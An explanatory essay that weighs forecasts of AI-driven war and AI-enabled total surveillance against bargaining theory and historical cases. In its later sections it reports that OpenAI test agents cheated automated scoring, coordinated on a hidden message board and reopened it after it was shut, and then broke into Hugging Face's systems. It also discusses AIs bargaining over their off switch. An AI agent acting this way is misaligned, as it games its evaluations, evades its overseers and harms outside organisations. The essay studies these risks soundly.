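# Predictions of AI-driven conflict and total surveillance: their assumptions and the historical evidence

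## What is predicted, and how such predictions can be checked

Two pessimistic forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) recur in public debate and research. In one, AI systems fight each other or push the states that rely on them into wars they would otherwise have avoided. In the other, AI lets a government watch nearly everyone all the time, and that government may never have to give up this power. Sceptics reply that people also expected ruin or total control from earlier technologies, and that those forecasts have a poor record. Much of the disagreement is about assumptions that anyone can at least partly check once the forecast is specific enough.

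Events in 2026 made both forecasts topical. In July OpenAI announced that its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) lists later disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and Google, the latest dated 23 October. OpenAI is still conducting its review and has notified more than 100 organisations that its models may have affected them, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*. The US military used AI to help choose targets in Iran, where it struck more than 13,000 in the first 38 days of the war, as Klare reported in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026). In October the Marine Corps made the AI program used, the Maven Smart System, available to all its commands, as Terrill describes in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available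 service-wide* (2026). Anthropic and the US Department of Defense are still in court over the use of Anthropic's model Claude. The department wanted Claude for "all lawful uses", Anthropic objected to mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and in March the department designated the company a supply chain risk. A California court threw out one designation in August, and the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld another in September by two votes to one, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Anthropic wants the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged the judges to refuse, as Foretek reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

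### Six predictions under two names

Press accounts often conflate several predictions. The Straits Times' *How runaway AI agents could pose an existential threat to humanity* is a typical example. Its title refers to agents that have escaped control, but people were in charge in most of the article's cases. An attacker used two commercial AI models against nine Mexican government agencies. A Chinese-speaking hacker group had a lead agent divide its jobs among sub-agents, and developers in Russia wrote software for a swarm of kamikaze drones. These cases are worrying, but they are evidence about what people do with AI, and only weak evidence about what AI systems would do on their own.

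AI-driven conflict is violence or sabotage that AI systems start, direct or escalate, either between AI systems or between states that rely on them. The definition covers two different predictions. The first is that two or more AI systems, with different owners or with none, will attack or sabotage each other. The intrusions of 2026 do not fit that description, because the roughly 700 OpenAI agents in the Hugging Face attack cooperated with one another and targeted a company's servers.

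The other prediction, that states will fight with AI, has a weak and a strong form. The weak form is that armies will use AI in war, which they already do. The strong form is that AI will cause or escalate wars where peace or restraint would otherwise have held. A list of AI-assisted strikes cannot establish the strong form, because it does not show that AI caused or escalated a war. Military AI is also not always an autonomous weapon, meaning one that selects and attacks targets without a human decision on each attack. Maven, for example, proposes targets, and human officers supposedly review each one before a strike order, though Klare cites analysts who fear that the review will become a formality.

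The prediction that AI will fight humans is separate from AI-driven conflict as defined here. It involves AI systems pursuing their own aims against the people who should be controlling them, and it could come true with only one such system. It matters here mainly because readers confuse it with the other two predictions. For example, an argument that AI systems would bargain with one another instead of fighting does not show that they would treat people well.

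Predictions about control can easily confuse mass surveillance with total surveillance. Mass surveillance collects data on many people but examines few of them, whereas total surveillance continuously monitors nearly everyone in a population and analyzes the data automatically. In *AI and Spying* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier makes a related distinction between surveillance and spying. A private detective who puts someone under surveillance reports where she went, whom she talked to and what she bought, while one who spies on her reports what she said. Computers made the first kind of report cheap decades ago, but people still had to listen to the conversations. Schneier expects AI to remove that limit and bring on an "era of mass spying".

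Lasting control is totalitarian rule that revolts, coups, succession or foreign defeat can no longer end. Some authors call it stable totalitarianism or lock-in. Total surveillance might help produce it, but a government could watch everyone and still lose a war, and a dictator with autonomous weapons that reliably follow orders might conceivably achieve it with little surveillance.

### Capability, use, effect, duration

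Each forecast contains four claims: that the capability will exist, that someone will use it, that this use will have the predicted effect, and that the effect will last.

| Claim | AI-driven conflict | Total surveillance and lasting control |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | AI systems can plan and carry out attacks, or steer the people who order them | Software can identify and follow nearly everyone and analyse what it records |
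| Use | Owners or governments give these systems access to weapons, networks or command | A government runs such software on its whole population |
| Effect | Fighting starts or escalates that would not have done so without AI | People give up opposition, or the police reach them before they can act |
| Duration | Nobody manages to stop the fighting or undo its results | No revolt, coup, succession or foreign defeat ends the rule |

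Claims about what surveillance can do, whether it is used and how it affects behaviour need separate evidence. Face-recognition software identifies passers-by by matching faces in camera footage against a database of known faces. Schneier on Security's *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged—and It Will Chill Social Progress* (2026) reports that China has over 600 million cameras and describes the case of Lao Duan, a man who had lost his job and defaulted on loans. When he visited Beijing, the system recognised him at a large intersection and displayed his face, name and identity number on a billboard with a message that he was untrustworthy. The case shows that the system can identify people and has been used for at least one purpose, but it does not show how such treatment changes people's behaviour, or for how long.

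On 18 March 2025, Hungary's parliament banned Pride marches, the yearly processions for LGBTQ rights, and widened the use of facial recognition. Police could previously use the technology only for infractions that carried a custodial sentence, but the new law allowed it for all infractions, according to Civic Space Watch's *HUNGARY*. ECNL's *Challenging facial recognition in Hungary* reports that observers saw facial recognition vans at that year's marches in Budapest and Pécs, and that the authorities opened criminal proceedings against the organisers. The police therefore had the capability and had at least begun to use it, although the presence of the vans does not prove that they identified people in the crowd.

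The predicted effect largely failed to appear. The Washington Blade reported that more than 100,000 people defied the ban and marched in Budapest, in one of the largest protests since Prime Minister Viktor Orbán took office in 2010. According to the European law journal eucrim, Orbán conceded defeat in April 2026 and left after 16 years in power, following the highest turnout in any election since 1990. In June, tens of thousands marched again, this time with police approval (Sasipornkarn, *Hungary holds first post-Orban Budapest Pride march*, 2026). Within about fifteen months, the capability claim had come true but the duration claim had failed.

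This single case favours sceptics because Hungary still held elections that a government could lose. It therefore does not test whether cameras can help a government keep control when voters cannot remove it. The size of the crowd is also a poor measure of the cameras' effect, because nobody counted the people who stayed at home for fear of the vans. The Schneier on Security essay calls this kind of self-censorship a chilling effect. It leaves few traces, and estimating it requires a comparison with similar people who did not expect to be watched.

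A prediction about how long something will last has to specify what will last, because a government can lose power while its surveillance laws remain in force. Orbán lost power in Hungary, but the legal authority for facial recognition survived. Modern Ghana's *LGBTQ rights in Hungary* quotes the campaigner Polgari, who told the press after the change of government that "nothing has been repealed". Some American cities raise the same issue on a smaller scale. Denver is dropping its licence-plate cameras from the company Flock, but a commentator quoted in Schneier on Security (2026) doubts that residents gain any privacy if a city merely switches to Flock's rival Axon.

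### Why the probabilities multiply

Most serious forecasts of this kind are conditional, stating what will follow if something else happens first. The Schneier on Security essay predicts profound effects on democracy and social progress if governments deploy AI surveillance "at scale", and it urges them not to. If they follow this advice, the prediction will be neither right nor wrong, because its condition will not have been met. A warning that people heed can later look like a false alarm, which makes it hard to count past failed predictions.

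A chain of conditional steps gets its probability by multiplication. Write C, U, E and D for capability, use, effect and duration, and read the upright bar as "given":

P(C and U and E and D) = P(C) × P(U | C) × P(E | C, U) × P(D | C, U, E)

A thousand imagined futures make the reason plain. Suppose the capability arrives in 900 of them. If governments use it in 80 per cent of those, 720 are left; if it works as predicted in half of the 720, 360 are left; and if the effect lasts in a fifth of the 360, the whole forecast comes true in 72 futures out of 1,000, or about 7 per cent. The numbers are invented, but the pattern is general. Someone can be 90 per cent sure of the technology and still think lasting control unlikely. (Seven per cent is also a great deal for an outcome that would be permanent, so a worried reader and a relaxed one might accept the same sum.)

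Multiplying the probabilities of successive steps is easy to misuse. Each factor has to be the probability given all the earlier steps, which is often higher than the probability of that step alone. Suppose only a fifth of authoritarian governments could entrench themselves, but half of those whose surveillance had already silenced the opposition could. The last factor should then be a half, which raises the total from 7 to 18 per cent. A sceptic can also make almost anything look improbable by dividing it into many small steps. Ten steps at 90 per cent each, for example, give a total of 35 per cent. If several separate routes lead to the same outcome, the probability of one route is only a lower limit on the probability of the outcome.

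### Base rates and false positives

A base rate is how often an outcome occurs in a group of comparable cases, called the reference class. Forecasters start with the base rate among past cases before they study what is different about a new one.

The Anthropic litigation is a small example. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse 2026) argues that the full court will probably rehear the case, because in three major cases since 2018 it reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. Those reversals are relevant, but they aren't enough to calculate a base rate. That requires counting all the comparable rulings that a losing party asked the full court to reconsider, including those it left alone. Collections of failed prophecies, or of warnings that came true, have the same weakness.

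Base rates also matter within surveillance, because they help determine what share of a detection system's flags are false positives, meaning harmless people or events flagged as threats. In a country of ten million people with 1,000 violent plotters, the base rate is one in 10,000. A system that flags 99 per cent of the plotters and 1 per cent of everyone else would flag 990 plotters and 99,990 harmless people. Fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct, even though the system classifies 99 per cent of people correctly.

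The result depends heavily on what the government is looking for. If the same system searched for something that a tenth of the population does, such as jaywalking, it would flag 990,000 offenders and 90,000 innocent people, so about 92 per cent of its flags would be right. The usual objection that false alarms will far outnumber correct flags is therefore strong when the target is rare plotters, but it is weak when the target is common behaviour, and weaker still where a government does not mind punishing innocent people.

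Published error rates can be ambiguous. Responsible Statecraft reports a 10 per cent "false positive rate" for Lavender, an Israeli system for selecting alleged militants in Gaza. This could mean that a tenth of the people on the system's list were not militants, or that the system listed a tenth of all people who were not militants. The first reading would mean 100 errors on a list of 1,000 names. The second would mean nearly 100,000 errors in a population of a million with few militants.

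### Why nobody can score a vague forecast

The Brier score, a common way to score forecasts, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 70 per cent scores 0.09 if the event occurs and 0.49 if it does not. A lower average over many forecasts is better.

These checks don't work on the claim that AI "could" pose an existential threat, because no course of events would contradict it. The Schneier on Security essay opens with a prediction that is also hard to check. It says that "in the near future" surveillance systems will be able to track everything people do in public, but gives no date and no test for "everything". A scorable version might give a 40 per cent probability that, by the end of 2030, at least one city of over a million people will automatically identify and fine most pedestrians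 who cross against a red light. Being this precise means covering only a fraction of the essay's concerns.

Claims about duration are the hardest to check. If a government falls, that refutes the claim that it would rule forever, but no number of years in power can confirm the claim. The best available substitute is to use shorter-term tests, such as whether the government's rule survives the death of its founder or a lost war.

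### Conflict, control and scepticism

There are three positions on these predictions. People who hold the conflict position expect AI to make fighting more likely or harder to stop. Those who hold the control position expect it to give some government control over its population that nobody can later end. Sceptics reject at least one of the four claims. Some doubt that the technology will be good enough, while others accept that it will be, but doubt that it decides who wins wars or who stays in power.

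Few people fit neatly into one position. In *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, Harris and Cho quote Anthropic's reasons for the two exceptions it wanted from the Department of Defense. On weapons, the company did not believe that today's models "are reliable enough to be used in fully autonomous weapons", so its warning about war rested on a doubt about capability that sceptics share. On surveillance, it called the mass domestic surveillance of Americans a violation of fundamental rights, which is a concern about control but not a prediction about how long any government would last. The Schneier on Security essay makes a strong claim about the technology's effect but also argues that bans and privacy law can still prevent its use. The positions can also conflict, since someone who expects AI to bring frequent and decisive wars has a reason to doubt that such control would last, because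 foreign defeat has ended this kind of rule before.

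## The forecast that AI systems will fight one another

The best argument for this forecast comes from political science. Scholars developed it to explain wars between states, and AI researchers borrowed it because it applies to any two parties that want incompatible things and have no authority above them to keep the peace. It starts from the fact that war destroys things both sides value, so two rational enemies should prefer some division of what they are fighting over to a war. This seems to count against the forecast, since very capable AI systems should, if anything, be better than governments at finding such a division. Anyone who expects them to fight has to explain what would prevent them from agreeing on one.

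### Why some deal should beat a war

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) framed the puzzle in the way that writers on AI later adopted. Suppose sides A and B dispute a prize worth 100. If they fight, A wins everything with probability 0.6, and each side loses 10 by fighting, whoever wins. Fighting is then worth 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 to A and 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30 to B. Any split that gives A between 50 and 70 is therefore better than war for both sides.

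This set of settlements is the bargaining range. If the prize is worth 1, A's chance of winning is p, and the losses from war are a for A and b for B, then A's share in a settlement can run from p − a to p + b. The width of the range is the two sides' combined losses, so more destructive weapons leave more room for a deal. The range exists even when one side is much stronger. If A's chance were 0.9 and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting, the range would run from 0.8 to 1, and B would do better to give up nearly everything than to fight.

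Fearon's result depends on three assumptions: there is some true probability of victory, neither side enjoys gambling with its survival, and the sides can divide the prize. He thought the last one rarely fails for long, because side payments or a lottery can divide almost anything. Mafia families, for example, have drawn lots for construction contracts. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argued that indivisible prizes are never a separate cause of war. He reasoned that a lottery would always be better than fighting, so the problem is that the loser may refuse to accept the result. Two AI systems would probably have less trouble dividing a prize than two claimants to a throne, since money and computing time come in small units.

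### How hidden strength can prevent a deal

The bargaining range can vanish if the two sides disagree about who would win. Suppose A believes its chance of winning is 0.8, while B believes A's chance is only 0.5. A expects 70 from a war and demands at least that much. B expects 40 from a war and will concede at most 60, so no deal is acceptable to both. In general, the range disappears when the gap between the two estimates, multiplied by the prize, exceeds the combined cost of war. In this example, the gap is worth 30 and the combined cost is 20.

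Fearon argues that two rational sides with the same information should reach the same estimate. If their estimates differ, at least one side must have private information, meaning knowledge of its own strength or resolve that the other lacks. Simply sharing that information may not resolve the difference, because a weak side would make the same claims as a strong one. If B accepted that A's chance was 0.8, the range would be 70 to 90, but at 0.5 it would be 40 to 60. A weak A could therefore gain about 30 by passing for a strong one, and B, knowing this, discounts what A tells it.

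War can then break out even though nobody has miscalculated. Suppose B thinks A's chance of winning is equally likely to be 0.8 or 0.5. A would accept an offer of 70 in either case, leaving B with 30. A would accept 40 only if its chance is 0.5. Offering 40 therefore gives B 60 if A accepts and a war worth 10 to B if A refuses, an average of 35. B does better on average with the lower offer, even though it carries an even chance of war. Powell describes this as a trade-off between risk and return, and in models of this kind the best offer usually carries some risk of war.

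Powell also doubts that private information can explain everything. Fighting shows each side what the other can do, so long wars should be rare, yet 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years. He also points to Britain in 1939, when Germany's occupation of what remained of Czechoslovakia made the British government more certain about what Hitler wanted and therefore more willing to fight. If better information can lead to war, there must be another obstacle to a deal.

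### How a shift in power can prevent a deal

That obstacle is the commitment problem, in which a deal would suit both sides but at least one of them cannot be trusted to keep it later. Suppose two sides are disputing a prize worth 100 a year for two years. A war now would decide who gets it in both years and would cost each side 10. One side is declining and would win a war with probability 0.6 now but only 0.1 next year.

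If the declining side fights now, it can expect 0.6 × 200 − 10 = 110. If it keeps the peace, it can get at most 100 this year. A war next year would be worth only 0.1 × 100 − 10 = 0 to it, so it would have to accept even an offer of nothing from the rising side. Peace is therefore worth at most 100 over the two years, which is less than 110, so the declining side attacks.

| Outcome | Declining side, two-year total | Rising side, two-year total |
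|---|---|---|
| War now | 110 | 70 |
| Best peace for the declining side without enforcement | 100 | 100 |
| Enforceable 60–40 split in each year | 120 | 80 |

Both sides would prefer the enforceable split to war, and both understand the situation. The rising side would willingly concede more to avoid an attack, but once it has given up all of this year's prize, it can offer only promises. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance, explains that both states want a guarantee but know it will be worthless once the balance has shifted.

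The example's result depends on the numbers and on who sets the terms next year. If the declining side's chance fell only to 0.3, war next year would still be worth 20 to it, and peace could be worth up to 120. The example follows Powell's basic model, in which one side makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer and keeps everything that peace saves. If the declining side could make that offer, it could hold out for 20 next year, and peace would again be worth more than war. Powell's conclusion is therefore limited to large, rapid shifts in power.

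Powell finds the same mechanism in two other situations. One is a first-strike advantage, where a side that holds back lets its opponent strike first, which has the same effect as a sudden loss of power (Leventoğlu and Slantchev 2007). The other is a dispute over something that makes its owner stronger, such as the Golan Heights in 1967, because a side that makes any concession is weaker in the next round of bargaining. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies the theory to states that might attack a rival before it builds advanced AI, but the theory applies equally well when the parties are AI systems.

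### Why AI might make these problems worse

Goldstein (2025), in *Will AI and humanity go to war?*, applies the bargaining model to a war between AI systems and humanity, so only some of his arguments, such as those about measurement, carry over to a war among AI systems. A score on a multiple-choice test cannot be converted into a chance of victory, and there are no past wars of this kind from which to estimate one. Developers also have limited insight into how a system will pursue its goals, because its strategies emerge from training and developers don't write them. Two AI systems would face the same difficulties in assessing each other. However, Goldstein also expects people to be overconfident because they won't take AI seriously as an opponent, and there is no obvious reason for an AI system to make that mistake about another one.

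Opacity alone does not make two sides disagree about the odds, because both can be equally unsure. In *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, an article from the research group Center on Long-Term Risk, Torges suggests that systems built by different developers may disagree because they have different priors, the probabilities they assign before seeing any evidence. These priors could depend on accidents of training, such as random starting values or the opponents a system happened to train against. One system could then make a serious threat that the other took for a bluff. This goes beyond Fearon's model, in which rational sides with the same information always agree.

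Cyberattacks often depend on flaws that the target doesn't know about, so a side that demonstrates such an attack to prove its strength also shows the target what to repair. Each side may therefore have to hide its best evidence of strength. If attacks also take few resources and both sides would lose little by fighting, the bargaining range is small, and a modest disagreement can remove it.

Fast changes in capability would worsen the commitment problem. Goldstein gives three reasons to expect them: more data and computing power predictably improve AI systems, some abilities appear suddenly, and AI can speed up the development of better AI. The two years in the example could shrink to the time between two model releases. Computing power might also resemble the Golan Heights, since systems could fight over it and gaining it would make them stronger. Goldstein sees similar trouble in any bargain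 over a system's right to improve itself or over its off switch, because even a partial concession shifts power.

But a side attacks preventively because it foresees its own decline, so an unexpected jump in capability gives neither side a motive beforehand. Rapid progress also gives little motive if two rival systems improve at about the same rate, because neither one's chance of winning changes much. The danger is greatest when one side can see that its rival is about to pull ahead and stay ahead.

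A third problem is that threats fixed in advance can lead to war even when both sides know the odds and can keep their promises. Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, also from the Center on Long-Term Risk, calls this the problem of incompatible commitments. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI with broadly human abilities.) In the first example, suppose A binds itself to accept no less than 65, while B binds itself to concede no more than 55. Both demands lie within the bargaining range, and either would have worked against a flexible opponent. But if each side commits before learning of the other's commitment, they fight a war that leaves A with an expected 50 and B with an expected 30.

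Governments can do this too, but software may make it easier. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Perimeter, often called Dead Hand, which the Soviet Union built to automatically guarantee nuclear retaliation if its leaders were incapacitated. Such a threat is credible because nobody can easily stop it, which is also why a false alarm could be catastrophic. Even giving people the power to override the system may not help much. In 2003 an automated US missile defence system shot down a British plane, killing both people on board, after operators who had a minute to intervene trusted the system.

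Torges adds that systems could commit themselves to different ideas of fairness without anyone having planned it. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and neither player gets anything if the other refuses. Average offers from Western university students are usually 42 to 48 per cent, but in fifteen small-scale societies they ranged from 25 to 57 per cent. A system that learned to reject low offers would be harder to exploit, but it might fail to reach agreement with one that had learned to make them. Greater intelligence would not necessarily solve this, because the systems would have to bargain over which rule of fairness to share. Each rule favours one of them, so that bargaining could fail in the same way. Torges allows that reasonable systems might agree on a rule through discussion, but sees no guarantee that training will produce such systems.

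A fight may also be hard to limit once it has started. Goldstein models this as a game in which mutual restraint is worth 0.4 to each side and mutual total war is worth 0.1. If only one side shows restraint, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. With these payoffs, a side should expect to do better by showing restraint only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same. States have often relied on conspicuous limits to keep wars restrained, such as a coast or the ban on nuclear weapons. Goldstein fears that AI and humanity would share no such limits, because AI systems may have no cities or civilians. This worry is weaker for two AI systems, which might be similar enough to recognise the same limits.

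### Could AI systems prove what they will do?

Clifton sets out, and then criticises, the optimistic reply that advanced AI systems would have ways of making peace that governments lack. A system could let its opponent examine a copy of it until the opponent understood its strength and commitments. That would settle whether A's chance of winning was 0.8 or 0.5. The two systems could then draw lots with the same odds as the war, which would give each the same prospects and save the 20 that a war would destroy. They could also jointly build a successor system whose goal was to uphold the treaty. In the two-year example, that successor could enforce the 60–40 split.

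This plan may work even if the systems would prefer secrecy. If strength is easy to prove, the strongest type of system has good reason to reveal itself. Those that stay silent then look weaker on average, so the strongest of them also has reason to reveal itself, and this continues until any silent system is assumed to be weak. This unravelling breaks down if a system cannot show its strength without exposing a vulnerability. Clifton suggests that in that case, copies of the two systems could inspect each other and report back only what a bargain requires. He cites his result with DiGiovanni that an efficient outcome is always available to systems that can make conditional disclosures and binding commitments.

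Clifton names several conditions that could put that outcome out of reach in practice. A system that stopped to build a more transparent successor might fall behind its rivals. AI systems might also become able to start destructive conflicts before they can redesign themselves or inspect one another, in which case early systems would be little better than humans at making peace. If the only way to learn how a complex system would act is to run simulations that take a lot of computation, a short, verifiable disclosure may be impossible. Finally, disclosure and credible promises cannot prevent incompatible commitments, because systems will sometimes have to commit before they know what others have committed to.

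Partial progress could make matters worse. Clifton points out that a system may threaten more readily once its commitments are more credible, and may then have to carry out more of its threats. Hammond and colleagues describe commitment as dual-use, since a device that makes promises believable can also make extortion believable. They wrote in 2025 that many of the results on mutual transparency between AI systems were still very much theoretical.

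Another obstacle is that the "code" of a current AI system consists largely of learned numbers, so an opponent who receives it cannot simply read off what the system will do. The opponent can run the copy and test it, but Goldstein notes that AI systems often behave unpredictably in situations unlike those they were tested in, and a war would be such a situation. The opponent also has to be sure that the copy matches the system in charge of the weapons. It is therefore reasonable to hope that disclosure will work for systems much more capable than today's, but there is little reason to be confident about the period before they exist.

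Torges thinks human developers should deal with the problem first. They could train their systems to be compatible or build a single system together, which would leave no second system to bargain with. He prefers developers to later, smarter systems because developers know less, and a developer who can't tell which bargaining rule would favour its own system has less reason to fight over the choice. Goldstein's proposals for preventing war between AI and humanity include measuring AI capabilities better, which would also reduce private information between AI systems, and capping the growth of those capabilities, which would also limit shifts in power between them.

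### What the forecast assumes

The forecast requires several AI systems of roughly comparable strength. If one system were far ahead, the others would do best to give in, and any fighting would probably be short. Goldstein limits his argument to AI with human-level power for a similar reason. As the gap in power widens, the stronger side loses less in a conflict, and eventually the model is no longer useful.

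The systems also need conflicting goals. They could develop goals that their developers did not intend, or get them from their owners. Hammond and colleagues stress that systems that faithfully serve their users can still end up in conflict if the users' interests diverge. Torges compares this to the Cuban Missile Crisis, in which both governments would have regarded nuclear war as a moral catastrophe and still came close to it. Including conflicts between owners makes the forecast more robust, because it no longer depends on AI escaping control, but also less distinctive. If the owners choose the goals and approve every attack, the result is an ordinary human conflict with new weapons. For the fight to be between the AI systems themselves, they must at least be able to issue threats and carry them out without human approval.

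Some goals would make war more likely than the examples suggest. Clifton discusses spite, where a system counts harm to its rival as a gain. That gain offsets some of the system's losses from fighting, which narrows the bargaining range. Extreme spite seems unlikely to him, but he warns that training could encourage milder forms. If developers select a system for outscoring its opponents, it can succeed by raising its own score or by lowering theirs.

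The third requirement is the means to do serious harm. The fourth is weak enforcement, and here the analogy with states is most doubtful. Fearon contrasts international politics with life inside a well-ordered state, where the threat of reprisal by a central government makes organised violence too dangerous for most people. Most AI systems, unlike states, run on computers whose owners can turn them off and must answer to courts. The analogy works better for systems that serve hostile militaries, or for systems that have escaped their owners' control and can stay out of reach.

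Even if all four conditions hold, the theory does not predict how often war will follow. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and compares explaining a particular war with explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. Bargaining theory is better at identifying what would make fighting more likely than at estimating its probability. Goldstein considers war between AI and humanity relatively likely, but he gives no probability, and the model can't supply one.

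### What AI agents have done so far

Hammond and colleagues distinguish three ways in which groups of AI systems can fail. In miscoordination, agents share a goal but cannot align their actions. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to reach an outcome that would have been better for all of them. In collusion, agents cooperate where people do not want them to. Their definition of conflict covers overfishing as well as war, so evidence of conflict in their sense does not necessarily support the forecast that AI systems will fight one another.

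They give examples of all three. For miscoordination, they trained one driving model on American rules for making way for emergency vehicles and another on Indian rules, which tell drivers to pull over to the opposite side. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. For conflict, they cite an experiment in which 15 language models managed shared resources such as a fishing lake. Even the most advanced models kept the resource from collapsing only 54 per cent of the time. For collusion, they cite German petrol stations, where margins rose by 28 per cent in markets with two competitors after the stations adopted pricing algorithms. The laboratory models are now old (the drivers were versions of GPT-3.5), so the exact rates matter little. More importantly, no agent in any of these cases attacked another.

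The largest real incident so far, the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, also involved cooperation. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities and had intended to keep the agents apart. Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate and hack* reports that about 1,200 of them nevertheless found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that more than half of them then joined the attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two staff members of the AI research organisation METR and an outside contractor, describes an attack that lasted several days and that the agents coordinated on an unsanctioned message board.

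The agents organised themselves by splitting large problems into smaller tasks and handing them out. One agent was responsible for about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Many agents had concluded that their test tasks were impossible, so they looked for ways to cheat the automated scoring. Hugging Face was not their original target. TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach* quotes a security adviser who traces the incident to roughly 200 tasks that really were impossible.

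The agents had begun cooperating months earlier. Eastland reports in *OpenAI's models secretly joined forces months ahead of hacking Hugging Face* that agents were leaving notes for one another as early as May, after one that was stuck on a task asked others for help. Agents working on different tasks joined in. According to SC Media's *OpenAI reveals agents planned ‘collective attacks’ via secret ‘message board’* (2026), an OpenAI researcher said they reasoned that helping the group "could save everyone time". OpenAI closed their channel in early July, but the agents opened another within days.

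The incident supports two of the forecast's assumptions, that AI agents can do real damage to an outside organisation and that the people responsible for them may fail to stop them in time, even inside a company's own test environment. It also shows that agents can form a large working group that nobody designed. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", which seems fair as a comment on people's control of AI agents.

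It is much weaker evidence about war between AI systems, because the agents had little to fight about. The Indian Express' *How did OpenAI’s agent swarm hack Hugging Face?* (2026) reports that one internal model powered the attack and that a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for only about 5 per cent of the malicious activity. Most of the agents were therefore copies of the same model, with the same owner, and one agent's success on its test apparently took nothing away from the others. The agents colluded, in Hammond and colleagues' terms, but bargaining theory would not predict a fight in that situation, so the lack of one does not count against the forecast.

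Copies of one model also may not always cooperate. Hammond and colleagues point out that two agents that each want to win the same prize do not share a goal, because only one of them can have it. OpenAI's agents might have behaved quite differently if they had been competing for a limited budget and able to disable one another. A fair test of the forecast would need agents with different owners, a scarce resource to divide and a real option to attack. War games in which language models play rival governments come closer to that, although the harm in them is only simulated.

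## The forecast that AI will push states into war

States already have opposing aims, weapons and no authority above them to enforce a deal, so this forecast needs fewer assumptions than one of war among AI systems. It can be true even if people still give the orders, as long as AI makes war more likely or worse. There are three main accounts of how this could happen. Automated forces could react to each other before anyone can stop them, leaders could fight more readily because they risk fewer of their own soldiers, or a government could attack a rival because it fears the rival's lead in AI.

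### Fighting that starts before people can stop it

Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who worked on US policy for autonomous weapons, describes the first possibility as a "flash war" in *Army of None* (2018). Suppose two states patrol a disputed strait with unmanned boats. A's boats fire if a hostile radar locks on to them, and B's boats lock their radar on to anything that comes within five kilometres. Both rules look defensive to the people who wrote them. One of A's boats drifts too close, B's boat locks on, A's boat fires, and B's network responds by launching missiles at A's nearest base. By the time the commanders read the first alert, both governments have an attack to respond to. Neither could have tested for this, because each keeps its rules secret.

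Scharre's analogy is the stock market crash of 6 May 2010. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, by the staff of the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission and Securities and Exchange Commission. Share indices were already down more than 4 per cent that day when, at 2:32 p.m., a large investor started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and resell within moments, bought some of the contracts and then resold them to one another repeatedly. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. That trading raised the volume, so the program sold faster.

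The price of the contracts fell by more than 5 per cent in about four and a half minutes. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the exchange halted trading for five seconds, after which the price steadied and began to recover. Meanwhile, the trouble had spread to individual shares and funds. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from their value moments earlier, and the exchanges later cancelled those trades.

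The crash is good evidence that automated systems can each follow their instructions and together produce a result that none of their owners wanted, but it is poor evidence of how such an episode would end in war. A single exchange handled the contracts, so it could stop all the traders at once, and no trader had to worry that the others would carry on. Nobody can halt two armies this way. A side that paused alone would be open to attack, and a missile strike cannot be cancelled afterwards. Regulators added trading halts for individual shares after the crash, but rival states would have to agree on an equivalent beforehand and then trust it in a crisis.

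Other differences make a flash war less likely than a flash crash. Computers trade all day, whereas governments can decide which weapons may fire without approval, and when. Ships and aircraft need minutes or hours to reach a target. A clash between unmanned boats might kill nobody, which would let both governments call it a malfunction. Cyberattacks are most like the market, because software on both sides can act within seconds at any distance. The danger therefore depends heavily on how much authority governments give their systems to respond to attacks as well as detect them.

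### Wars that cost the attacker fewer soldiers

The second mechanism follows from the bargaining model. In the earlier example, each side lost 10 by fighting, and any settlement that gave A between 50 and 70 was better than war for both. If machines do A's fighting and its loss falls to 2, the range shrinks to between 58 and 70. A deal is still possible, so A's smaller loss does not by itself cause war. But A will now demand more, and a smaller disagreement about A's chances of winning can rule out a deal. The two sides' estimates previously had to differ by more than 20 percentage points, and now more than 12 is enough.

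Remotely piloted drones provide the longest record of what leaders do when an attack puts none of their pilots at risk. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism counted 563 US strikes, most of them by drones, in Pakistan, Somalia and Yemen during Barack Obama's presidency, compared with 57 under George W. Bush. This is consistent with the worry that leaders use force more often when it puts fewer of their own people at risk. However, Obama also had far more armed drones available, and the count does not show whether he would otherwise have sent soldiers or crewed aircraft, or done nothing.

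Lin-Greenberg's *Wargame of Drones* (2022) had national security professionals play through crises in which an opponent shot down either a drone or a crewed aircraft. Players were more willing to send drones than crewed aircraft on risky missions, but they also responded less forcefully when a drone was shot down. The second finding fits a real case from June 2019, when Iran shot down a large US surveillance drone. President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that the expected 150 deaths would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft.

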